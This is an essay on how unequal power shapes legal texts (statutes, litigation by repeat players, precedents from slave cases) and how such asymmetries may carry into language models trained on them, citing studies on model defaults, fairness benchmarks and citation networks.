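# Power asymmetries in legal texts and the AI models trained on them

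## Legal texts, training data and the kinds of unequal power

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, including legal texts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists court decisions, legislation, patents and legal treatises among the contents of the datasets that developers use. Most of the people who wrote those texts had votes, money, lawyers or bargaining power, while many of the people who had to live under them had none of these. A power asymmetry is a lasting difference between groups or parties in their ability to shape, use or escape legal rules, and a model that learns the law may also learn the results of such asymmetries. This matters more as people take their legal problems to chatbots and as some researchers propose that AI systems should take their standards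 of conduct from law.

### What legal texts are and who writes them

A legal rule sets the conditions for a legal outcome. For example, a landlord can win an eviction suit without a hearing if the tenant does not answer by the deadline. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of tests of legal reasoning for language models, lists the Constitution, federal and state statutes, regulations and court opinions as the sources of such rules in the United States. Legislatures write statutes, and government agencies write regulations within limits that statutes set. Judges write opinions, which explain what a dispute was about, who won and why. Lawyers call these opinions collectively case law.

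A court's opinion can affect people who had no part in the dispute. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts treat as authority for similar cases. A lawyer who relies on one therefore argues that the facts of the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. Precedent carries most weight in common-law countries such as England and the United States, while civil-law countries such as France rely more on written codes. Kolt and colleagues describe a process in which courts test rules against real disputes and the law becomes more detailed as precedents accumulate.

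*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a paper on AI in the role of judge, points out that judges do not always give their real reasons in their opinions, and that textbooks often describe an idealized system in which judges follow the law and never make it. A model trained on both learns the official account of how judges decide. For example, if a judge in 1950 distrusted a witness because she was a woman, the opinion may record only that her testimony was unconvincing.

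Private parties write contracts, such as leases, loans, employment agreements and terms of service. Courts will enforce a contract against whoever signed it, although often one side drafts all of it and the other just signs. A legal corpus is a large collection of legal texts that researchers use to train or test a model. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) holds more than 250,000 UK court cases, most from this century and the oldest from the 16th.

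### How a model learns from text

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, software gives the model a passage, has it predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this billions or trillions of times produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

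Post-training adapts the base model to its job. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a chosen dataset, such as good answers to legal questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers can also add legal text earlier, during pre-training. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes a version of BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in hidden words, trained for an extra million steps on 3,446,187 American court decisions from 1965 onward.

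Pre-training includes no check on whether a sentence is fair. Suppose "five days" follows the words "the tenant must answer within" in ninety training passages, and "ten days" follows them in ten. The weights that best predict this text will give "five" a probability of about 90%. A program that always picks the most likely continuation will output "five" every time, so a pattern that is common in the text can become nearly universal in the output. Adding context to the prompt, such as the state and the year, changes the odds, and post-training can too, but when the prompt leaves a detail out, the model tends to follow the frequent pattern.

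In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured one such default. They gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, without naming a country. An annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules they used. Without further instructions, between 16% and 29% of the English answers relied on U.S. rules alone, depending on whether the model's developer was Chinese or American. Most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. When the models were told to give a single answer, the U.S. share rose to 74.5%, with a higher share for the Chinese developers' models (81.1%) than for the American ones (69.6%). Wang and Suresh suspect the cause is that much English web text comes from American settings, but their test cannot separate this effect from those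 of later human feedback or hidden settings in the commercial systems.

A second experiment deals more directly with law. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker drew on American states' conflicting rules on damages, hearsay evidence and noncompete agreements (contract terms that stop a worker from joining a competitor). They gave models a rule and a set of facts to which the rule gives a definite answer. Some were majority rules, which most states follow, some were minority rules, and some were invented rules that no state has. A model that only applied the rule it was given should have done equally well on all three kinds. The models did best on majority rules, worse on invented rules and worst on minority rules.

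The models did worse on real minority rules than on invented ones, which is odd because an invented rule should be the least familiar of all. Doyle and Tucker's explanation is that the common rule interferes with the uncommon rule that contradicts it. They used the number of states that share a rule as a stand-in for how often it appears in training text, which is reasonable but indirect. The majority rule is also not necessarily the one that favors the stronger party. Still, new protections for tenants or workers often start out in a few states, and the models did worst on rules that few states share.

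### Three forms of power asymmetry

Explicit exclusion is the easiest form to recognize, because the rule names the group it disadvantages. *Sex Equality in Family Law* (2012) finds that the Napoleonic Code, Anglo-American common law, classical Islamic law and many systems of customary law all gave men control of the family's property and required wives to obey their husbands. Much of this law is gone. The World Bank's *Changing Laws, Changing Lives* counts 37 economies with equal family law for men and women in 1970 and 85 in 2024, when 105 still lacked it. A World Bank brief on family law reform reports, using 2026 data, that 22 economies do not give women equal rights over land and buildings.

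A facially neutral rule gives one group a regular advantage in practice without naming that group. Until the end of 2024, a California tenant had five court days to answer an eviction suit, while defendants in most civil cases had 30 days, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2347 (Kalra)* (2024), an analysis of the bill that changed the rule. A tenant who missed the deadline could lose by default, without the court hearing the tenant's side. The deadline was the same for rich and poor tenants, but it was much harder to meet for a tenant who first had to find a lawyer, perhaps in a county with very few, than for one who already had a lawyer on call. The answer form was also technical, with more than a dozen possible legal defenses to choose from, as CalMatters (2024) reported. The deadline has been ten court days since January 1, 2025, according to the San Francisco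 Rent Board.

The committee noted that around 40% of California eviction cases ended in default, a figure from a 2018 report by a tenants' organization. That figure does not measure the harm done by the five-day deadline, because some of those tenants presumably had no defense and the committee suspected that others never received the court papers. The rule also had a defensible purpose, which was to let landlords recover their property quickly. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the deadline was unjust. Such disagreement is typical of facially neutral rules, and it makes them harder to deal with than a rule that bars women from owning land.

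Access is unequal when few people can afford to use a right, even if the rule is fair and the deadline generous. A divorcing parent in Czechia may have a good claim to shared parenting but no money for a lawyer. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), which tested chatbots on a Czech divorce of this kind, notes that cost leads laypeople to search online or ask a chatbot instead. If so, the people with the least access to lawyers are also among the most exposed to the models' errors. Rights can also fail in practice for other reasons, such as weak state enforcement. In the survey behind the World Bank's *Women's Economic Opportunity Laws Only Half Enforced Globally* (2026), legal experts estimated that laws on equal economic opportunity for women are, on average, only half enforced.

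These forms of unequal power can overlap, as when an eviction involves both a short deadline and a tenant who cannot pay for advice, but they differ in how visible they are in text. Anyone can find explicit exclusion by searching for the words. The unequal effect of a facially neutral rule becomes clear only when someone compares the rule with the record of who wins. Unequal access may leave no text at all, because a claim that nobody can afford to bring produces no court opinion.

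### What "bias" can mean

People who complain that a legal AI system is biased may mean different faults. One is statistical error. A model that tells a California tenant today that she has five days to respond is wrong, perhaps because most of its training text predates the reform that changed the deadline. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) calls this temporal drift, and newer data is the obvious remedy. Another fault, which no change in the law would fix, is unjustified treatment by the model, as when two tenants describe the same eviction and the model advises one to fight and the other to move out because their names suggest different ethnic groups.

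The third thing called bias is an accurate description of an unjust practice. According to the World Bank's family law brief, widows and widowers have unequal inheritance rights in 43 economies. Suppose a widow in an economy where widows inherit less than widowers asks a chatbot what she will inherit, and it gives the correct, smaller figure. She needs that answer, because an equal figure would be false and might cost her money. But if a bank uses the same model to estimate how much surviving spouses can afford to borrow, the model again applies the inheritance law correctly, and women get smaller loans. The disadvantage spreads from inheritance to credit without any factual mistake.

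Emory and Grossman divide the subject differently, into discriminatory bias, statistical bias and what they call positive-tendency bias, which is a model's useful leaning toward likely outputs. Without it, autocorrect would treat "teh" as just as good as "the". This last category is helpful because it shows that a model stripped of every tendency wouldn't work. But they also hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, and the bank's loans look like a counterexample. The model's output matches the law exactly, so the problem lies in the law and in the bank's decision to build on it.

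Many fairness tests would miss this because they only check whether a model treats groups alike. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. Ignoring them can be a mistake in law. The U.S. military draft applies only to men, and a store that bans headgear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The paper therefore separates descriptive tests, about the world as it is, from normative tests, about the world as it should be. Its own legal test is descriptive. A team member with legal training built the questions from American case law, and the correct answers follow the law as it stood at the end of 2024, even in situations that look morally bad.

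A high score on that test means that a model gets the law right, but doesn't show whether the law is good. A low score is also ambiguous. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reused only the normative half of the benchmark, on the grounds that a wrong answer to a factual question may come from missing knowledge rather than a failure to recognize when groups should be treated differently.

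### Information and value signal

The widow uses the inheritance rule to learn her legal position, while the bank uses it to help decide how to treat people. The bank's use is a step toward treating law as a value signal, meaning data from which an AI system is supposed to learn what it ought to do. A developer would be fully using law this way if it trained a model to treat the smaller share as the right share for a widow. If someone in a country with equal inheritance then asked the model to draft a fair family settlement, it might draft an unequal one.

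Developers have already used legal texts in this second way. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models, a list of principles for the models to follow, drew some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted, and others from Apple's terms of service, a contract the company wrote for its own customers. The revised constitution does not. Kolt and colleagues want to go further with legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Under one version, an AI system that markets a product would refrain from fraud, as a human seller must.

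During pre-training, a sentence such as "the widow takes one quarter" has the same effect on the weights whether the developer wants a model that can report the rule or one that will act on it. Developers can try to separate these two uses afterwards through fine-tuning, human feedback and written principles, but they have to decide which parts of the law the model should follow and which it should only be able to describe.

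Court decisions reflect the prejudices and social norms of their time, and software that automates their analysis may reinforce these without anyone intending it. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) warns of this in its own corpus, the decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, but does not measure the effect. For AI models trained on legal texts, the questions are how much of the unequal power behind those texts ends up in the models, how much of it developers can remove without damaging the models' knowledge of the law, and whether law with this history is still a good source for AI systems to learn what they ought to do.

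## How lawmaking and litigation come to favour stronger parties

A model can learn unequal power from legal texts only if the texts contain it. Long before language models existed, political scientists and legal scholars were studying how it gets there through legislatures and courts. They found that stronger parties have advantages in both, but they still disagree about how large those advantages are. In some fields of law, the weaker side has done rather well.

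### Who could vote and who could lobby

A legislature can pass a law without representing the people who must obey it. Britain's Master and Servant Act of 1823 let magistrates send a worker who quit before the end of a contract to prison for up to three months with hard labour. An employer who broke the same contract faced only an order to pay the wages owed. Landowners held most of the seats in the Parliament that passed the Act, and very few of the workers could vote for its members.

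Colonial governments took such rules abroad, where the people subject to them had even less say in lawmaking. In 1859 the British government of India passed the Workman's Breach of Contract Act after Calcutta's employers petitioned for it. A magistrate could order a laborer who had taken an advance on wages to do the work, and could impose up to three months in prison if the laborer refused. The council that passed the act had no Indian members. A year later it enacted the Indian Penal Code, which a commission under the British politician Thomas Macaulay had drafted in the 1830s. The code became a model for other colonies. India replaced it only in 2024, almost 77 years after independence, so Indian courts have produced more than 150 years of decisions on wording that no Indian voted for.

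The histories of the two contract laws are roughly what one would expect if representation matters. Parliament gave the vote to many urban working men in 1867 and stopped treating a worker's breach of contract as a crime in 1875. Few Indian laborers could vote, and they stayed under the 1859 act until the colonial legislature repealed it in 1925, fifty years after the British reform. The vote was probably not the only cause, since British workers also had strong unions by the 1870s.

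Organized groups have an advantage in lawmaking even when everyone can vote. Suppose a new rule lets lenders add $5 to the fees of a million borrowers, and ten lenders share the $5 million. No borrower will travel to a hearing over $5, but each lender has $500,000 at stake and can afford a lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in 1965 that small groups with large individual stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. But when the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues through Congress, they found that the side with more resources was only modestly more likely to win.

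### Whose preferences predict American policy

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known attempt to measure who gets their way in American lawmaking. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether people favored a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

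Each of the three measures predicted policy when tested alone. Bashir (2015), who reprinted the results in a critical review, gives coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups, where a higher number means a stronger link between support for a change and its adoption. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, the last of which is statistically no different from zero. A change that one in five affluent people favoured had about an 18% chance of adoption, and one that four in five favoured had a 45% chance. The chance stayed near 30% regardless of how many average citizens favoured the change.

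Average citizens still often got the policies they wanted, because they mostly wanted the same things as the affluent, although Gilens and Page considered this a coincidence. The affluent weren't an elite in the usual sense, since a household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page used this group as a stand-in for the truly rich, whose opinions few surveys capture.

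Because the two income groups agree so often, it is hard to tell whose opinion influences policy. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir tested how much this matters by simulating data with the same structure, in which average citizens had real influence. Their true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, yet the method estimated their influence at essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. He also noted that the full model explained only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes, which is little for a theory about who rules the country. In the 185 cases where the two groups took opposite sides, average citizens got their way 47% of the time.

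That last figure is weaker evidence of near equality than it seems, because most proposed changes fail, so a group that tends to oppose change will often "win" without influencing anyone. Suppose the groups disagree on 100 proposals, the middle opposes 60 of them, and 30% of all proposals pass for reasons unrelated to either group. The middle then gets its way on 42 of the proposals it opposes and 12 of the 40 it supports, a win rate of 54% with no influence. Bashir himself noted that average citizens preferred the status quo more often when the groups disagreed. *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?*, a 2020 article that tried 22 definitions of disagreement, concluded that win rates are an unreliable measure. When it instead compared how often proposals passed, it found that the preferences of the affluent made a significant difference in cases of disagreement and those of the middle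 did not.

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns raised an objection that this reply does not answer. He found that even when middle-income and affluent people support policies to different degrees, policy ends up about where it would be if lawmakers had listened to the middle and ignored the affluent, because both groups tend to rank policies in the same order. If 70% of the affluent and 60% of the middle want one policy, while 30% and 20% want another, a lawmaker who listens to either group will choose the first.

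The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* reports that studies with the same design found a bias toward affluent citizens in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which have stronger unions and cheaper election campaigns. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell (2024) compared opinion with policy on about 3,000 issues across a wider group of countries and found that the rich had a small advantage. According to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*, the differences between countries were larger than those between rich and poor within them, and neither economic inequality nor campaign finance rules explained them.

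Policy probably leans toward the better-off, but nobody has established by how much. These studies also provide little evidence about most of the law that ordinary people encounter. Gilens and Page could only study changes in federal policy that a national pollster had asked about, which excludes rules such as how many days a tenant has to answer an eviction suit.

The law could come to favour stronger parties even if every statute began as a fair compromise. Galanter's 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* took this argument from the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy. Opinions about what is fair change over time, and a legislature can update only some of its rules. Suppose that over thirty years opinion shifts toward tenants on twenty questions and toward landlords on twenty others, and the legislature has time for twenty reforms. If landlords are better at getting legislators' attention,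 they might obtain fifteen of these and tenants five. Each rule was fair when it passed, but the rules as a whole now favour landlords more than current opinion does.

### How a repeat player shapes precedent

Most of Galanter's article is about courts. He offered it as a set of conjectures and started from the parties rather than the rules. A repeat player is a party that uses the courts often, such as a bank, an insurer or a prosecutor. A one-shot litigant, such as a divorcing spouse or someone hurt in a car crash, uses them rarely. Repeat players are usually richer, but some are not. People whom the police repeatedly arrest for drunkenness, for example, are often in court but gain nothing from it.

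A repeat player can prepare for a dispute in advance, for example by writing the contract and keeping the records that a judge will later want to see. It has specialists on hand, so each new case costs little to start. Its lawyers also get to know the court staff. Galanter cites a study of debt cases in which the clerk arranged the schedule to suit the heaviest users and tended to be more receptive to the creditor's story because he knew the creditor and not the debtor.

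The parties also want different things from a case. A woman who has lost a hand in a machine doesn't expect to bring another such claim, so she has no reason to refuse a good settlement for the sake of future victims. The manufacturer's insurer wants to save money on her claim, but it also cares about the rule that will govern the next hundred claims. It therefore has reason to settle cases that might set a precedent against it and to fight those that might set a favourable one. Galanter concluded that precedents can be expected to favour repeat players such as the insurer.

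Suppose an insurer's home policies require "prompt notice" of damage, and no court in the state has decided what "prompt" means. In one year, ten customers report water damage late, each claiming $20,000, and the insurer denies all ten claims.

Three of the customers have good excuses for giving late notice. One was in the hospital, another was serving overseas, and the third had a leak hidden behind a wall. A judge would probably sympathize, and might rule that late notice doesn't matter unless the delay harmed the insurer. So the insurer pays these three in full, on condition that they drop their suits. Four more have middling cases, and settle for $10,000 now rather than gamble on $20,000 in two years. An eighth customer can't find a lawyer for a claim of this size and gives up.

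That leaves two customers with weak cases. One ignored a dripping ceiling for eleven months. She loses at trial and does not appeal, so the ruling does not bind other courts. The other waited a year and threw away the ruined floorboards before the insurer could inspect them. He also loses, but he appeals. The insurer spends $60,000 on the appeal, three times what the claim is worth, and asks for a broad ruling. The court holds that notice after 60 days is never prompt, regardless of the reason for the delay or whether it did any harm.

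The next year a customer comes home from three months in the hospital to a flooded kitchen. Her excuse is as good as that of the earlier hospital patient, whom the insurer paid in full, but her lawyer finds the case about the floorboards, and the insurer offers her nothing. The insurer's first ten disputes cost it $100,000 in settlements, plus legal fees. It can expect to pay little or nothing for ten more like them. No judge was corrupt or hostile to policyholders, and the man with the floorboards may have deserved to lose. A legal corpus would probably contain the opinion in his case and nothing about the seven settlements.

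Companies have chosen which cases to fight with future rules in mind. Galanter quotes a study by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay of car manufacturers whose dealers sued them under a new federal law on good faith. The manufacturers could spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted favorable rules for later cases. They settled cases where the facts favored the dealer and fought the rest. The U.S. government was also selective, taking about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs.

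The strategy can fail because courts don't have to cooperate. Most American states, for example, require an insurer to show that late notice harmed it before it can refuse a claim. Galanter acknowledged that legal tradition, outside ideas and judges' preferences all shape the rules, but he wrote that they do so only when somebody brings a case, and that repeat players have more control over which cases reach a decision.

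Lawyers are in court as often as any insurer, so hiring one helps a one-shot litigant, but it doesn't close the gap. An insurer's lawyer may advise it to give up one case to protect a hundred others, but professional ethics forbid a lawyer with a hundred injured clients to sacrifice one for the rest, because she owes loyalty to each. Galanter also cites research showing that for all but the largest injury claims, a lawyer loses money by preparing the case thoroughly instead of settling early.

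Even a good rule may not help the people it was meant for. Galanter describes a study of Detroit's landlord-tenant court after tenants gained new defenses, for example against landlords who had broken their own obligations. Landlords still got everything they asked for in 97% of cases. Tenants raised the new defenses in only 3%, though the researchers thought many more had a valid one. A model trained only on the new rules would overstate how well protected Detroit's tenants were.

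### What later studies confirmed

Many studies have since compared how successful different kinds of litigants are. Individuals do relatively badly against organizations and governments, which Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, calls one of the most consistent findings in the study of law and society. In a typical study, Donald Songer and his colleagues examined the U.S. courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, gives their figures for how often each kind of party won when it appealed.

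| Party that appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|
| Federal government | 51.3% |
| State and local governments | 45.5% |
| Businesses | 30.8% |
| Individuals | 26.1% |

Lempert accepts the numbers but doubts that they prove Galanter right. The large gap is between governments and everyone else, while businesses beat individuals by less than five points. Governments may also win more because their lawyers drop weak cases. These lawyers have more cases than time and earn the same salary whether or not they appeal, while a private lawyer gets paid for an appeal even if it fails. Most repeat players are also rich or powerful, and few studies can separate the effect of being a repeat player from that of wealth or power. In criminal courts, where repeat players are often poor, experience as a defendant brings longer sentences.

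His more surprising claim is that we don't know whether the strong come out ahead in litigation. If an insurer settles the cases it would lose, it will win most of those that reach a judgment, even if it pays out in most disputes. Businesses that sue individuals over debts in small claims courts win the vast majority of their cases, but they often collect only a fraction of the money. When the psychologist Neil Vidmar counted as wins only the cases in which the business secured at least half of what it had asked for, its advantage disappeared. Creditors may also win because they are owed the money, so if 95% of the debts are genuine, a 95% success rate is no sign of bias.

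I find Lempert's doubts convincing about win rates, but less so about precedent.

A company can pay out in most of its disputes and still win most of those that set precedent. Catherine Albiston's study of lawsuits under the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, which Lempert discusses, illustrates this. An employer can ask the judge to end such a case before trial. If the judge agrees, the ruling for the employer may be published as an opinion. If the judge refuses, the worker will often settle, which produces no opinion. Lempert objects that Albiston showed neither that employers planned this pattern nor that it caused later workers to lose. That objection matters for Galanter's theory of strategy, but the published cases would lean toward employers either way.

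Other studies found conditions under which the advantage shrinks. Yoav Dotan compared richer and poorer parties who challenged public agencies in Israel's High Court of Justice. The differences in success were small and disappeared when the poorer parties had lawyers. Epp suggests that judges on national high courts have more freedom to help weaker parties if they want to, although lower courts may not follow their lead.

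### Does law create economic power?

Galanter took it for granted that some parties are richer than others and asked how this affects the law. Another line of thought holds that law helped make them richer in the first place.

Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer at Columbia University, argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that property law puts pressure on workers to accept employers' offers. People usually call a wage bargain free because nobody forces the worker to take the job, but a worker who refuses it still needs food. All the food in the shops belongs to someone, and the police will stop her if she takes it without paying. To pay she needs money, and if she owns nothing she has to get it from someone who does, usually by working on that person's terms.

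The employer is under pressure too, because the law lets workers withhold their labor and a factory without workers earns nothing. The wage depends on how long each side can hold out, which legal rules affect. For example, a ban on picketing weakens the workers, and unemployment benefits strengthen them. On Hale's view, a judge who rules on picketing helps decide how much workers earn, even if the opinion mentions only trespass.

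Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, extended the idea to modern finance in *The Code of Capital* (2019). In her account, an asset such as land, an invention or a promise to pay becomes capital when the law protects its holder's claim more strongly than other people's claims. One such protection is priority. If a homeowner goes bankrupt, the bank with a mortgage gets its money from the house first because its lawyers secured its claim in advance, while a dentist he never paid has to share whatever remains with the other creditors. Other protections make a claim last longer, bind strangers to it or let its holder convert it into cash. Pistor stresses that private lawyers create much of this protection by combining old rules of property, contract and corporate law in new ways that courts later enforce.

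Members of critical legal studies, a movement that began among American law professors in the 1970s and included Kennedy, also argued that precedents and principles usually allow a judge to justify more than one result, so the judge makes a political choice and the opinion presents it as a matter of logic. This may be true of many hard cases, but it is in tension with the idea that legal rules systematically favour the strong, because if the rules can justify almost any result, the skew must come from the people who apply them.

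The Marxist historian E. P. Thompson gave the best-known reply to the view that law is just a tool of the powerful. His *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is about the Black Act of 1723, which made dozens of offenses punishable by death, among them hunting deer in disguise and cutting down young trees. Thompson found that the act served a small circle of politicians and landowners, but he still ended the book by calling the rule of law "an unqualified human good".

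He reasoned that law helps rulers only if people believe it is fair, and that people will stop believing this if it never is. Courts therefore have to follow their own rules at least some of the time, even when a powerful man loses. The rules then limit the rulers who made them, and poorer people can use them too, as English villagers did when they went to court over their rights to common land. Morton Horwitz, a historian in the critical movement, answered in 1977 that formal equality before the law also lets shrewd and wealthy people use its procedures to their own advantage, which is close to Galanter's earlier point about repeat players.

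Thompson and Horwitz can both be right, since a rule may restrain a landowner in one case and serve him in the next. Thompson's evidence is evidence against the view that the powerful always get what they want from courts. Hale claimed that the division of wealth depends on the rules, not that the rules always favor owners, so Thompson's findings do little to weaken his argument. If Hale is right, weaker groups should be able to improve their position by changing the rules.

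### What weaker groups have won

One-shot litigants have sometimes changed the law without a grand strategy. In the 19th century, American courts held that a worker could not sue an employer over an injury caused by a fellow worker. According to Galanter, injured workers weakened this rule by continuing to sue. They had no other recourse, and lawyers took their cases for a share of any winnings, so suing cost them little.

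Galanter thought that organization usually works better, a second theme of his article that readers often overlook. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) made itself a repeat player in its campaign against covenants that barred Black families from buying homes. It chose its cases for the legal rule they might produce, while the neighborhood associations on the other side had no long-term plan. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that courts could not enforce such covenants. Tenants' unions and class actions, which combine many small claims into one large one, can shift the balance similarly. When California's governor vetoed funds for a legal aid program for the rural poor, an official defended the veto by complaining that the program had "an economic leverage equal to that of a large corporation".

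Epp found support for this theme in later research. Organized campaigns for equal pay changed how people understood and applied the law, and legal aid lawyers helped establish a right to housing for homeless families in some states. Experienced representatives, whether or not they were lawyers, improved people's chances in hearings before government agencies. But while Epp finds that some one-shot litigants have gained since 1974, he thinks the truly poor still get very little from the legal system. Employers have adapted by handling more discrimination complaints inside the company, and many businesses now use standard-form contracts to keep disputes out of court.

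We cannot safely assume that a legal corpus favors stronger parties by a fixed amount. Published employment cases may lean toward employers because of which cases end in an opinion, whereas the law on workplace injuries moved toward workers over time. In eviction cases, the written rules may favor tenants more than the courts that apply them do. Averaging across these fields would hide such differences, so anyone studying what a model could have learned has to measure the skew in each field separately and define a fair result for that field.

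## Precedents from slavery and the question of tainted origins

American courts still rely on decisions about enslaved people, though the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Lawyers call these decisions slave cases, which include any dispute in which an enslaved person was a party or the property at issue. Some are about whether a person was free, but more settle disputes between heirs, buyers or creditors over who owned someone. The enslaved people had the most at stake but usually had no say in the case, so if unequal power affects precedent anywhere, it should do so here.

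### How often courts cite slave cases

In *The Precedential Weight of Slavery* (2023), the law professor Justin Simard drew two random samples of American decisions from before 1866, one of 200 slave cases and one of 200 cases of any kind. He counted later citations using the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard's digital collection of nearly seven million American decisions.

The slave cases had a mean of 8.6 citations, compared with 14 for the general sample. The difference is not statistically significant, and a few heavily cited cases account for much of it. The medians were 5 for the slave cases and 4.5 for the general sample. The 94 cases in the general sample that came from slave states are a closer comparison, with a mean of 6.8 and a median of 3. Judges have therefore cited slave cases about as often as other southern decisions of the time, which suggests that they have not been avoiding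 slave cases.

An old case can also have influence through the cases that cite it. Simard found 19,798 decisions that cite his sample of 200 slave cases indirectly, through another case. Another scholar had estimated that the published reports contain about 11,000 slave cases, 55 times the sample, so Simard scaled his count up to roughly a million. Together with the slave cases and the decisions that cite them directly, this comes to about 18% of all published American decisions. Almost 35% of the cases in the sample's network came from states without slavery. *Citing Slavery Special Issue* (Simard and Maxwell, 2025) reports unexpected influences on the law of Michigan.

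The 18% is probably too high. Scaling up by 55 assumes that the networks of different slave cases hardly overlap, but a modern opinion on wills may lead back to a dozen slave cases, and the method would then count it about a dozen times. Chance overlap alone would lower the estimate to about 16%, and cases on the same subject presumably overlap more. The 18% also mostly reflects how densely judges cite one another, since the same arithmetic gives about 25% for 11,000 ordinary cases of the period. Simard warns that his count gives a passing mention the same weight as a careful analogy and ignores whether the later court disagreed.

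Simard also directs the Citing Slavery Project, an online database of slave cases and the decisions that cite them. His latest count, given in The Conversation, is more than 12,000 slave cases and more than 40,000 cases that cite them. Other published figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Michigan Public (2023) reported 11,000 slave cases and a million that build on them, but the first number was the estimated total and the second included indirect citations. The team had collected only about 8,000 slave cases around that time. America's Black Holocaust Museum's *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today*, a copy of an Associated Press story, mentions "more than 7,000 direct citations", which must be a narrower measure.

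The results also depend on what researchers search for. Bicoy, Maxwell and colleagues compiled the project's list for the northern states by searching for "slave" and "negro" in decisions from before 1876. They then read the results and dropped decisions that mentioned an enslaved person only in passing. Their cutoff was ten years later than the one for Simard's samples.

The count of 40,000 is a reason to doubt the 18%. Simard had projected from his sample that between 75,000 and 110,000 decisions would cite a slave case directly. The team may still be adding citations, but the count would also fall short if many opinions cite several slave cases.

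### From Amy to a farm in Tennessee

In *Gannaway v. Tarpley* (1860), a father and his children went to the Tennessee Supreme Court over who owned an enslaved woman named Amy and her ten children, which depended on the wording of a will. Courts are wary of outside testimony about what a will meant to the person who wrote it, because witnesses could in effect rewrite the will. The judges nevertheless held that a court may hear about the circumstances in which he signed it, such as what property he had.

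No court cited the decision between 1971 and 2004, but the Tennessee Court of Appeals has cited it three times since. In one of these cases, *Valerie J. Hargis, et al. v. Fredalene Fuller*, Judge Highers (2005) had to decide what Barney Fuller meant by "my homeplace" in his will. The will left a 35-acre farm to his children, subject to his wife's right to use it for life, but another clause gave her only the "homeplace" for life. The children argued that this meant about an acre. His widow testified that he used the word for the whole farm, because he had lived there since he was a little boy. Highers quoted *Gannaway* on why a court may hear facts about "the state of the testator's property" (the testator is the person who made the will), and the widow won.

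The property in Fuller's case was a farm with a trailer and a former restaurant on it, while the property in *Gannaway* was Amy and her children. Highers does not mention them when he quotes the decision. According to Simard, the other two opinions did not discuss the facts of the case either. Judges often leave out the facts of an old case when they only need a familiar rule from it. But the omission is also typical of how judges cite slave cases. In 80% of the modern decisions that rely directly on one, the judge does not acknowledge that it involved slavery.

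### Labels for slave cases

*The Bluebook*, the leading American citation manual, introduced a label for cases involving enslaved people in a 2021 printing. A law journal that follows it should now write "*Gannaway v. Tarpley*, 41 Tenn. 572 (1860) (enslaved persons at issue)". The rule is in the manual's section for journals, but some courts seem to expect lawyers to follow that section too.

Commercial citation services such as Westlaw and Lexis put warning signs on cases that later courts have overruled or criticized. The signs concern a case's standing as law, so a decision like *Gannaway* can go without one as long as no court rejects its point about wills. Rebecca Zietlow, reviewing Simard's work for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that he has called for research tools to identify precedents based on slavery. His Citing Slavery Project does this, and its database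 entry for the case, *Gannaway v. Tarpley, 1860*, includes the line "This case is about slaves or slavery." The entry lists 20 citing cases, whereas Simard's article gives 25.

The law professors Will Baude and Stephen Sachs objected to the *Bluebook* label. They argued that the law treated enslaved people like ordinary property, so some slave cases simply state ordinary rules. In their view, law has to abstract from circumstances to treat like cases alike, and good scholars can decide for themselves when slavery made a difference. Simard replies that scholars have had a long time to do this and mostly haven't. Property textbooks of the 1920s and 1930s, for example, used slave cases to teach general principles without commenting on slavery.

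### Did abolition cancel these precedents?

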